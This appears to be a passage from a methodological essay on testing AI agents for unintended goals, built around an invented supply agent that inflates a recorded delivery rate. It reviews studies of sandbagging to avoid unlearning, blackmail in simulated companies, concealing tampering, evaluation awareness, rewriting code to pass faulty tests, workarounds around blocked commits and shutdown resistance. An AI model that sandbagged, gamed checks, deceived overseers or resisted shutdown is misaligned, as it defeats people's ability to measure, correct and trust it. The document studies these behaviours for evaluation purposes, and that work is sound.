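Clarifying the instructions can make an apparent goal disappear. Aditya and Gerson studied a setting in which DeepSeek R1, an open model, took an easy math test. R1 was given a file stating that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning, meaning training to remove the skill. It scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores brought the penalty, it scored that low in only about 1% of runs, so it was certainly able to score above 50%. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and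 the obvious explanation is that R1 had the goal of avoiding being altered.

R1's reasoning text suggested a more mundane explanation. The instructions included the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and R1 often concluded from this and the 50% rule that the user wanted a low score. The researchers tried two sets of edits, which both removed that sentence and lengthened the file. The first also labeled the passage about consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore. The second moved the passage into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but models were not supposed to see it. Gerson and Aditya report in a companion post on designing such tests that R1's sandbagging fell to 6.5% with the first set and 4.2% with the second. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%.

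The experiment's strength is that the penalty stayed in force, so if R1 had been underperforming to escape unlearning, it would still have had that reason after the edits. However, the longer file and the "ignore" label could also have made the penalty less noticeable. A control with an equally long file that left the user's wishes ambiguous would help separate this effect from the effect of making those wishes clear. Even so, if a label was enough to make R1 give up its own preservation, that aim would have been very weak.

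### Does obeying an instruction count against a goal?

An instruction that clarifies what people want should stop a confused agent and make little difference to one that already knew. We learn much less from a prohibition, because an agent that had misunderstood its task would obey it, and so might an agent that had an unintended goal but gave more weight to following explicit orders. If the supply agent stops overfilling X as soon as the ministry forbids it, we can conclude at most that the agent's preference for X, whatever its source, is weaker than its tendency to obey.

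An agent pursuing an unintended goal might also obey a new instruction because it suggests that someone is watching. To check, investigators can vary both the instruction and whether the agent believes that people review its orders. If a clarification stops the excess only in runs where the agent expects a review, confusion would not explain the difference, since the clarification contains the same information in both cases.

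*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes an experiment in which a model working as an agent in a simulated company has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Adding three permissive lines to its instructions, including encouragement to use personal information to achieve its goals, raised the rate of blackmail from 18% to 68% in Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% in Gemma 3 12B. The post concludes that the models already had the capability and that their default behavior hid it. That is a fair claim about capability, but it doesn't follow that the models had been holding back an aim, because telling a model to use personal information to achieve its goals comes close to suggesting blackmail. A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, extends the experiment to 22 models and adds conditions that change whether the model is monitored, which is more useful for testing whether an aim stays the same.

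So sensitivity to instructions is evidence against an aim that overrides everything else. It is weaker evidence against an aim the agent pursues unless told not to, and such an aim can still leave a hospital without supplies.

### How an edited input can mislead

An edit usually changes more than the investigator intended. After building more than 20 test settings, Gerson and Aditya recommend writing instructions with one clear interpretation, not giving the model both a bad action and an excuse for it, and using situations that could really occur. They also prefer cases with several plausible causes and behavior that isn't obviously predictable from the model's training. The ministry can't choose its case, but it can follow the first three recommendations whenever it writes an edit.

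**Interacting factors.** In Aditya and Gerson's funding-pitch experiment, changing only the country cut Kimi K2.5's rate of warnings by 6 percentage points, which could be chance. Once they had removed several other reasons for concern, changing the country cut the rate by 16 points, from 19% to 3%. The formula in *Propensity Inference* assumes that factors act independently, and a brief search for interactions found no significant ones. But interactions take many runs to detect. In a balanced test like the one on the supply agent, estimating how one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many runs as estimating either effect alone to the same precision.

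**Incomplete edits.** In the same experiment, the researchers tried to remove the ethical problem by having the company track vehicles instead of people. Kimi K2.5 stopped mentioning human rights but still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs, down from 84%, so the measured fall in warnings probably understates how much ethics mattered. Investigators could easily make the same mistake with the supply agent if they change X's logging software in the inputs but forget last month's report, which still shows X with a 99% delivery rate. A copy that reads the report has good reason to keep favoring X, and the investigators could wrongly reject the goal explanation.

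Editing an input can change more than the edit was meant to change. To test whether legal concerns led Kimi K2.5 to give warnings, Aditya and Gerson added a legal assessment to a version of the case in which the surveillance helped to move people off land wanted for infrastructure. A general statement that everything was lawful cut the rate of warnings from 62% to 33%, while an assessment citing particular laws cut it only to 46%. If the edits had changed only the model's belief about legality, the more detailed assessment should have reduced warnings at least as much, and the researchers can't explain why it didn't.

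Changing the inputs worked better in another case. DeepSeek R1 found a note in which a supposed earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy in order to keep models out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. The difference is unlikely to come from R1 trusting its own notes more than an employee's, because it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

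A sensible precaution is to also test a dummy edit of the same length and in the same place as the real one, with content that should not matter, because extra length may itself affect behavior. In *Propensity Inference*, more irrelevant material was associated with more unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's.

**Starting from an unusually bad case.** Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behavior, so they adjusted their workplaces until some appeared. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then delete the threat, the rate of misbehavior will probably fall whether or not the threat was the cause, because they tuned everything else with the threat present. The team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors. An incident investigation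 has a similar bias because it starts from a case chosen for being unusually bad. The ministry should compare its edited runs with fresh runs on the unedited inputs, not with the original incident.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognize that it is probably being tested and change its behavior as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues searched their transcripts for this evaluation awareness, using another model to flag any run in which the AI suspected or believed the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the runs checked, usually as a suspicion rather than a firm belief. Its rate varied from 2% in one workplace to 69% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached 91% in the workplace where it reviewed transcripts for cheating. For models from other developers, the few flagged runs were either ambiguous or flagged by mistake.

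The edits changed how often the models suspected a test, which is a worse problem than a high rate that stays the same across conditions. Goal conflicts made the Claude 4.5 models more suspicious, with odds ratios of up to about 2, and the factors for human review and for whether the act would work had effects of similar size. An edit could therefore change behavior through the incentive it was meant to alter or by making the scenario look more like a test. The researchers considered estimating how much awareness affected unsanctioned behavior but found that they could not do so with their data.

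A model's noticing that a scenario is artificial does not always distort the result. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that senses a simulation from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts to it. Only the second has a clear way to game the result. On the funding pitch, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned investors about as often in those runs as in the rest. Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs from the analysis, which did little harm because there were so few. If an edit makes suspicion more common, excluding the suspicious runs would leave two groups that differ in more than the edit, so investigators should report the results with and without those runs.

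All these figures are minimum rates because they count only the suspicion that the model writes down. The best protection is to give the model less reason for suspicion. Investigators can start from the transcript of the real incident, as Anthropic did with its own agents' break-ins, and change as little as possible. For the supply agent, that means keeping the real stock levels and messages from officials, and altering one field in the warehouse records along with every other entry that would differ if that field had always held its new value.

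## Introducing obstacles to measure persistence

Investigators can test how strongly an agent pursues an outcome by making it harder to reach and measuring the agent's persistence. Suppose the edited inputs show that the supply agent's excess shipments follow the recorded delivery rate. The ministry can then require extra approval forms. If one form is enough to stop the excess shipments, a simple control will do until someone repairs the model, but if the agent works through sixteen, it probably shouldn't be placing orders at all.

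### Raising the cost in steps

The test uses copies of the agent connected to a stand-in for the ordering system. Investigators choose an obstacle they can increase in steps, such as the number of forms the agent must complete before sending surplus stock to warehouse X. In the stand-in, X should be the only site that logs goods on dispatch. Otherwise the agent could switch to another site, which calls for a different test. The obstacle should also not indicate what officials want, because a form headed "discouraged shipments" is partly an instruction.

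Each copy starts fresh and faces one level of the obstacle. Investigators record how many forms it completes, how often it tries again after a refusal and how many actions it takes in total. They also record when it gives up, what it writes when it does and what it does with the stock instead.

Some agents will fill in any form put in front of them, so the test needs a comparison. Other copies therefore face the same forms when shipping to warehouse Z, which serves a hospital that needs the goods. Here are invented results for 50 copies under each condition:

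| Forms per shipment | Copies that ship surplus stock to X | Copies that ship needed stock to Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 48 |
| 1 | 45 | 48 |
| 2 | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | 37 | 46 |
| 8 | 24 | 42 |
| 16 | 9 | 35 |

About half the copies give up on X at eight forms, while most complete sixteen for Z. So something attracts the agent to X, but less strongly than an ordinary delivery to a hospital in need. The investigators had to vary the number of forms to see this, because the shipments to X would have looked unstoppable if they had tried only one form, and the agent would have seemed to have little interest in X if they had tried only sixteen.

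A gradual decline in persistence suggests that the agent is weighing the effort against whatever it gets from X. With a stuck rule that specifies X, persistence would probably stay constant until the forms became too difficult to complete. If persistence drops suddenly at one level, investigators should first check whether something in the stand-in broke.

Persistence doesn't reveal the reason for the effort, though. A copy that believes there is a severe outbreak near X would also have good reason to fill in sixteen forms. To distinguish these motives, investigators can repeat the whole series with X logging goods on arrival. Only an agent pursuing the recorded rate should then give up much sooner.

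### Leaving a way to stop

The agent must have a legitimate way to give up. Here, it could leave the surplus in the central store and report that the shipment needs more approvals than it seems to be worth. Without that option, giving up would mean failing the assigned task, and the test would measure what the agent would do to avoid failure.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* deliberately closed every acceptable route to the models' goals, and the models consistently chose harmful actions over failure. When ethical routes were open, they preferred those. These results show what a model with no acceptable option might do, but they would greatly overstate how far the same model goes when it can simply stop. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also advises against impossible tasks in which the bad action is the only plausible way forward.

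What an agent tells its operator matters as much as whether it continues past an obstacle. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a test that contradicted their specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test in all 120 attempts, and Kimi K3 did so in 83 of 120. Gemini never mentioned the contradiction. Kimi explained it clearly in 70 of those 83 cases and asked the team to correct the test, so an operator reading its reports would usually have known about the problem.

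Asking an agent what it would do cannot replace the test. In the same study, Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, and Gemini chose one only twice.

### Measures from biology and psychology

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence into a number that can describe a bacterium or a person. They count how often something moves toward its goal after a disturbance, then subtract the moves that would have gone that way by chance:

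P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would be toward the goal if they were made at random in the same surroundings. P is 1 if every move is toward the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than chance.

In one demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along grid lines. Lee and McShea repeated this 40 times with the source in different places. When the finger was three to four grid units away, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought it closer, compared with 44% expected by chance. Persistence was therefore (0.71 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.48.

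The person could feel the heat only within about four units on average. Farther out, up to 12 units, persistence was between about 0.09 and 0.26, although the person wanted to find the source just as much. An agent that has lost the information it steers by can look equally aimless. Investigators testing for pursuit of the recorded rate should make sure the copies can still see the delivery reports.

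For the other demonstration, Lee and McShea used tracking data on *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward an attractive chemical, checking each bacterium's position every half second. Persistence was only about 0.04 in most of the channel, meaning roughly 52% of moves were toward the chemical. A bias that small is easy to detect with the roughly 25,000 moves recorded in most parts of the channel, but it would be undetectable in 40 orders from a supply agent.

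The formula works for orders as well as movements. Suppose surplus stock can go to any of four equally suitable sites, including X, so an agent choosing at random would send a quarter of it to X. After the ministry adds a form, 28 of the next 40 surplus shipments still go to X. Persistence toward X is (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.6.

Lee and McShea also measure plasticity, the ability to reach a goal from different starting points. They plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, fit a line and take

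Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line, and the person scored 0.18. They warn that the two experiments were too different for a meaningful comparison of species. They nevertheless cite the contrast, with high persistence but low plasticity in the person and the reverse in the bacteria, as a sign that the two properties are partly independent. Their thought experiment is more convincing. Someone who always has a goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags is persistent and very inefficient. A supply agent that takes four actions to complete each form when one would do is similar, and its slowness says more about its skill than its aim.

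Neither score can show that something has a goal. A ball in a bowl keeps returning to the bottom after a push, and few people would say the ball has a goal. Both the goal and the agent must also stay the same throughout the test.

The idea of increasing the required effort in steps comes from psychology. In a progressive-ratio task, the subject must do more work for each further reward of the same size. A rat might press a lever once for the first food pellet, twice for the second and four times for the third. Psychologists use the last requirement it completes, called the breakpoint, as a measure of motivation.

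Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a task with a similar structure. A model had to estimate the height of a block and could measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. For a block 7.5 cm high, averaging the measurements reduces the typical error from 0.75 cm after one measurement to about 0.38 cm after four and 0.08 cm after a hundred. Each measurement takes the same effort but improves the estimate less than the one before, so the number a model takes before answering is a rough measure of its persistence.

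### A stuck loop also continues

Everitt and colleagues point out a flaw in this measure. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so a long run of identical commands can make another one the most likely continuation. Some of the models, especially the weaker ones, got stuck in such loops while measuring blocks, and a simple count of measurements would have made them look extremely diligent. Everitt and colleagues reported medians to limit the effect of these runs, but a median can't show which of the remaining measurements were deliberate.

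Ordinary software can also keep repeating an action, as when Knight Capital's trading system sent out runaway orders in 2012. Investigators therefore need observations that distinguish pursuit of an outcome from repetition.

| Change | Pursuit of an outcome | Stuck loop |
|---|---|---|
| An error message explains why an order failed | The next attempt deals with the error | The same order again |
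| Someone else brings about the outcome | Effort stops | Effort continues |
| The outcome loses its value | Effort falls | Effort continues |
| Investigators delete the repeated attempts from a copy's message history | Effort resumes | Repetition probably ends |

The error message is the easiest change to make but not the most informative. Repeating an order unchanged is sensible when a server is overloaded, and a simple script can wait longer after each failure. Investigators would learn more by having someone else bring about the outcome. For the supply agent, they could have the stand-in record every delivery in the country as complete, whatever the agent does. An agent that had been pursuing the recorded rate would have no reason to fill in another form for X, while a looping agent would keep filling them in.

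An agent that stops at that point isn't stuck in a loop, but it may still be following a simple rule, just as a thermostat switches off the heating when the sun has warmed the room. Psychologists use the third change to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, because a habit depends fairly little on the value of its result. The ministry could drop recorded deliveries from its monthly report and see whether the agent still works to raise them.

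### Unwilling or unable

An agent that gives up early may simply lack the skill to continue. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by measuring a model's skills separately, predicting how well it could do if it used them fully, and comparing that with what it does:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score predicted from skills − random score)

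All three scores are averages over many runs. The result is 1 if the model makes full use of its skills and 0 if it does no better than by acting at random. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its skills.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill predicts 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1/2, because it achieved 1 cm of the predicted 2 cm gain over random choices. A model with less measuring skill and a predicted height of 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

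Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks for four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, although each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared |
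| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights beforehand |

They tested each skill separately, such as estimating one block's height or building a tower as instructed. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made full use of those skills.

The team queried the eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their skills. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but went ahead after measuring each only once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers.

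Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that the answer didn't matter, but encouragement fell far short of closing the gap between its performance and its ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had the models build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a set height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that scored highest on the other tasks were also the most willing to rebuild. This is some evidence that persistence is a stable property of a model, though all the tests involved stacking blocks.

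These findings come from models that developers have since replaced several times. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Investigators can reuse the method, but they would have to run new tests on a current agent.

A low score on the assigned task may mean the agent is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. The ministry can check for this by calculating the score for two outcomes. The figures below are invented.

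| Outcome | Random allocation | Predicted from skills | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real deliveries on time | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Recorded deliveries on time | 80% | 99% | 98% | 0.95 |

Lack of skill would be a poor explanation for these results, because the prediction already accounts for the agent's skills. But the calculation assumes the agent does its best when investigators test each skill. If it underperforms on purpose, as DeepSeek R1 did on the math test, its measured skill will be too low, which will make its measured goal-directedness too high.

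### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In the experiment where Kimi K2 Thinking forced its change through in 13% of runs, old errors blocked the commit. The number of old errors varied, and Kimi used workarounds less often when it had fewer errors to fix.

Following instructions took more effort when there were more errors, while a workaround took about the same effort however many there were. In the runs with workarounds, Kimi still pursued the commit but gave up on the laborious way of achieving it. A fixed rule such as "leave old errors alone" should have produced about as many workarounds with five errors as with 500. A smooth decline in workarounds as errors become fewer fits a trade-off between effort and obedience much better, and *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition toward less effortful actions.

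Inability could still explain part of the trend. A longer list of errors takes more skill to fix, so Kimi may have used some workarounds only after trying and failing to fix the code. Investigators could test this with the comparison that Everitt and colleagues use, giving Kimi the same errors as its only task and measuring how often it fixes them all. If it nearly always succeeds, inability is a poor explanation for the workarounds.

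The reasoning text also contained excuses, including a claim that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* still concludes that Kimi was being lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but admits that this could easily be wrong. Kimi K3's openness about its faulty test fits that conclusion, but is weak evidence for it, because K3 is a later model and was doing a different task.

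A lazy agent complicates the measurement of persistence because it gives up early on everything, including an unintended goal. A low breakpoint for shipments to X would therefore be reassuring only if the same agent worked much harder for shipments to Z. Laziness also limits what the ministry can achieve with paperwork. If the ministry required sixteen forms for every order, an agent like Kimi might start looking for ways to skip them.

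### When the obstacle is an order to stop

An order to stop can also be an obstacle. The best-known experiments with one led to a dispute about what the models were pursuing. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave language models a series of math problems. Partway through, Palisade told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 often resisted, sometimes even when its instructions had told it beforehand to allow the shutdown.

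The models might have been trying to survive or just to finish the problems. Both explanations predict resistance here, because a model that has been shut down can't do any more math. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to distinguish between these explanations by varying a similar setup, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

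| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell it to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put allowing shutdown before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

These rates count a run as compliant only if Gemini proceeded to the shutdown immediately, so a run in which it looked around first and then complied counted as a failure. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so its rates are not comparable. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

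The last row is the best evidence against a survival aim. Its result did not depend on the clarified instructions, and resistance disappeared once the math was finished. A model trying to complete its task would stop resisting at that point, but a model trying to survive would have as much reason to resist as before, and the threat of replacement should have made that aim more visible. Still, 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival remains possible.

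Gemini may not have taken the shutdown seriously. In 89% of the runs where it was told to allow shutdown but did not, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This weakens the setup as evidence for or against a survival drive.

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their setup and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. Palisade's researchers reply that they never attributed the resistance to a general survival drive and that they too think it comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. They add that telling models that shutdown takes precedence over everything else did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested.

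So the two groups agree on more than the publicity suggested, and differ mainly over how far ambiguous instructions explain the behavior. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argues that a model may recognize that staying on helps it achieve its goals and still give more weight to an explicit order. In that case, stopping the behavior with an instruction would show only which consideration was stronger. One of the researchers answers that the models may have reasoned this way about their immediate task, but that the experiment provides no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter replies that reasoning this way about the immediate task is precisely the problem, since staying on is useful for almost any task.

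An operator can act without settling that argument. Resistance that continues after a clear instruction but stops once the task is finished looks like pursuit of the assigned task by unacceptable means. Palisade's remaining cases may fit this pattern, and they would worry a hospital or a ministry even if no model had a goal of self-preservation.

Palisade's researchers also point out that with enough attempts, one can find wording that removes almost any behavior, and often wording that produces it, so a result means more if it appeared early in the search. They say they first saw the resistance in roughly the second setup they tried. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and its cheating was very difficult to stop by prompting, yet most of it disappeared when the model played against a human.

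Later work has not settled how common resistance is. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance by a model controlling a physical robot. In simulated trials, as before, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) grants that some leading systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could well be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

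The ministry could adapt the last row of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment by ordering some copies of the supply agent to stop just before the monthly delivery report closes and others just after. If only the first group resisted, the report would be the likely reason. If both groups resisted equally, investigators would have to look for another aim or an ambiguity in the order.

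## Breaking a route to see whether the system finds another

Investigators can slow an agent's usual route to an outcome by requiring an extra approval form. They can also close the route completely and see whether the agent finds another.

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. When nothing is in the way, both move in a straight line. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. For the filings, James wrote, "the path is fixed; whether it reaches the end depends on accidents". For Romeo the end is fixed, and the path can change as often as necessary. (The CoinRun agent resembled both, since it found its way past unfamiliar obstacles but then jumped against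 the end wall forever.)

Iron filings keep pressing toward a magnet when a card blocks them, so continued effort would not distinguish them from Romeo trying to reach Juliet. Switching routes is stronger evidence of a goal because a single goal can explain every new route, while a mechanical explanation needs a separate rule for each. Suppose investigators close three routes in turn, and each time the supply agent can choose among four equally convenient substitutes, only one of which raises the recorded delivery rate. An agent choosing at random would have a 1/64 chance, or about 1.6%, of picking that substitute all three times. If an agent pursuing the recorded rate has an 80% chance of finding it each time, its chance of doing so all three times is about 51%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 33 in favor of goal pursuit over random choice.

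The ratio would be much lower if the rival explanation were a rule such as "send surplus stock to the site with the highest recorded rate", because that rule would also pick the right warehouse three times. The routes should therefore be of different kinds, such as using another warehouse, switching to short local trips, and asking warehouses to log goods earlier, since no simple rule about warehouses would produce all three.

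### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they choose their actions if those actions affected the world differently. This definition is narrower than the usual one for AI systems with tools. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

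Kenton and colleagues use the example of the rock to criticize the method of Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether a goal or a rule better describes what a system did. The rock did exactly what something trying to block the pipe would have done, so a method based only on actual behavior might classify it as an agent. Investigators therefore have to create situations that have not yet occurred.

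In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A mouse with a habit of going right would keep going right.

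Kenton and colleagues also show how to tell whether a system values something for itself or only for what it leads to. If the mouse cared about its position only because of the cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

They use a similar break to check whether a system responds to consequences at all. If it does, it should stop adapting its choices when they no longer have any effect. The ministry could tell a copy of the supply agent that surplus shipments no longer count toward the recorded rate, but keep displaying the ranking of warehouses by rate. An agent that simply follows the rule of sending surplus stock to the warehouse with the highest recorded rate would keep doing so, while an agent pursuing a higher rate would have no reason to.

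These tests work only if the system knows about the change. The mouse could learn about the ice from repeated trials, and a supply agent could read about a new policy in a message. Many simpler systems cannot learn about such changes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent, though they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training has fixed the policy and only retraining would change it. Such a network can still steer competently toward a wrong outcome, so a system that fails the test is not necessarily safe.

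Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice, which no supply agent does. When these assumptions fail, the procedure can also report a choice where there is none. The definition is more useful for deciding which experiments to run than for detecting agents automatically.

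### Finding out what the system keeps steady

Investigators need a good guess about the agent's aim before they can choose which route to close. William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, devised a test for finding out what a person or animal is trying to keep steady. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
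2. Disturb that variable, after predicting how far it would move if the system did nothing about it.
3. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the system is controlling the variable, it should move much less than predicted. Powers looks for at least a tenfold difference.
4. Check that the system's own actions are what cancels the disturbance.
5. Prevent the system from sensing the variable and disturb it again. If the system still cancels the disturbance, the guess was wrong, and the investigator has to try another variable.

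Powers gives the example of a police car following ten feet behind a speeding driver at 75 miles per hour. When the driver slows down, so does the police car. An observer who guessed that the officer was controlling speed would see that the officer didn't resist the change in speed, while the distance between the cars stayed the same. In early experiments described in The Psychologist, Powers had people use a joystick to keep a cursor where they wanted it.

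For the supply agent, the two candidate variables are the recorded delivery rate and the share of shipments that actually arrive on time. In this invented example, the agent sends 40% of its shipments to warehouse X, which logs goods on dispatch and so records every shipment as on time. The other warehouses log goods on arrival. At every warehouse, 90% of shipments arrive on time, so the recorded rate is 94% and the actual rate is 90%.

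Investigators disturb each variable separately in a copy of the system. One week, a flood on the road to warehouse X makes most trucks going there late, though the agent could use a train instead. Another week, a software fault at the other warehouses records a third of their on-time deliveries as late.

| Disturbance | Recorded rate if orders stay the same | Recorded rate observed | Actual rate if orders stay the same | Actual rate observed |
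|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood on the road to X | 94% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Logging fault at the other warehouses | 76% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

The agent let the actual rate fall by the full 20 points during the flood. During the logging fault, the recorded rate would have fallen by 18 points if the agent had changed nothing, but it fell by only one because the agent raised X's share of shipments from 40% to about 83%. These results fit an agent that controls the recorded rate and are evidence against one that controls actual deliveries, provided that the agent could see the late arrivals and knew about the train.

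Investigators should then check that the recorded rate stayed up because of the agent's orders, and not because a warehouse manager corrected the log by hand. Next, they can hide the recorded rate from some copies of the agent and repeat the fault. They would also have to hide the individual delivery entries, since the agent might work out the rate from those. If these copies still move shipments to X, something other than the rate is guiding them.

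Other candidate goals may remain, such as maintaining the number of entries marked "delivered". Investigators could test for this by halving the available stock, which would reduce the number of deliveries without changing the rate. An agent trying to maintain that number would probably split the stock into smaller shipments.

Powers warns that a controlled variable shows almost no correlation with either the disturbance or the system's actions. In the example, an official reviewing the week of the logging fault would see a steady recorded rate and a huge rise in shipments to X. People are most likely to ignore the steady rate, but it matters because it is the variable the system is controlling.

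A thermostat passes this test because it controls the temperature of a room, but if its heater breaks, it won't find another way to warm the room. To find out whether a system can switch to another means, investigators still have to disable the one it is using.

### Breaking a route in an isolated copy

The copy should have no connection to real services, and any passwords it finds should not work outside the stand-in. It also helps to set up the environment fully in advance. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests in which an AI auditor simulates the environment as the agent acts. The simulation made it hard to work out why an agent had misbehaved, so the researchers reproduced the misbehavior in a static environment and varied that environment systematically.

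Investigators then disable one tool or destination and leave several substitutes, each serving a different candidate goal. The substitutes should require similar resources and be equally easy to find. The agent should also be able to stop and report the problem. In the supply agent example, the ministry closes X and leaves the five options below. The results shown, for 60 copies of the agent, are invented.

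| Option after X closes | Explanation that predicts it | Copies choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Distant depot that unloads slowly but logs on dispatch | Pursuit of a high recorded rate | 38 |
| Warehouse beside the supposed outbreak | Confusion from old case counts | 7 |
| Warehouse that unloads at any hour | Rush to empty the central store | 6 |
| Hospital that is short of masks | Pursuit of deliveries where people need them | 4 |
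| Keep the stock and report the closure | Willingness to stop | 5 |

If the copies had chosen evenly, about 12 would have picked the depot. But they might have picked it for some other reason than its logging, so the investigators should install its logging software at a different site and run the test again. If most copies then choose that site, the logging explains their choice. Making every site log on arrival would then help distinguish a goal from the rule about the highest recorded rate.

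Lee and McShea's plasticity measure compares paths from different starting points, whereas this test keeps the starting point the same and removes one of the agent's means of reaching the goal.

Aditya and Gerson ran a similar test with the funding pitch, changing who would receive Kimi K2.5's email but keeping the content the same. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi responded to the recipient's financial stake and that public accountability was not its main goal. If it had been, Kimi should have told the reporter more often.

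However, a board also has a right to see internal legal documents and a reporter doesn't, so the same rates could come from respect for confidentiality. Testing a recipient with money at risk but no right to the documents would help separate the two explanations. Kimi also couldn't choose the recipient, and letting it choose would better test what it was trying to achieve.

### Gemini and the missing number

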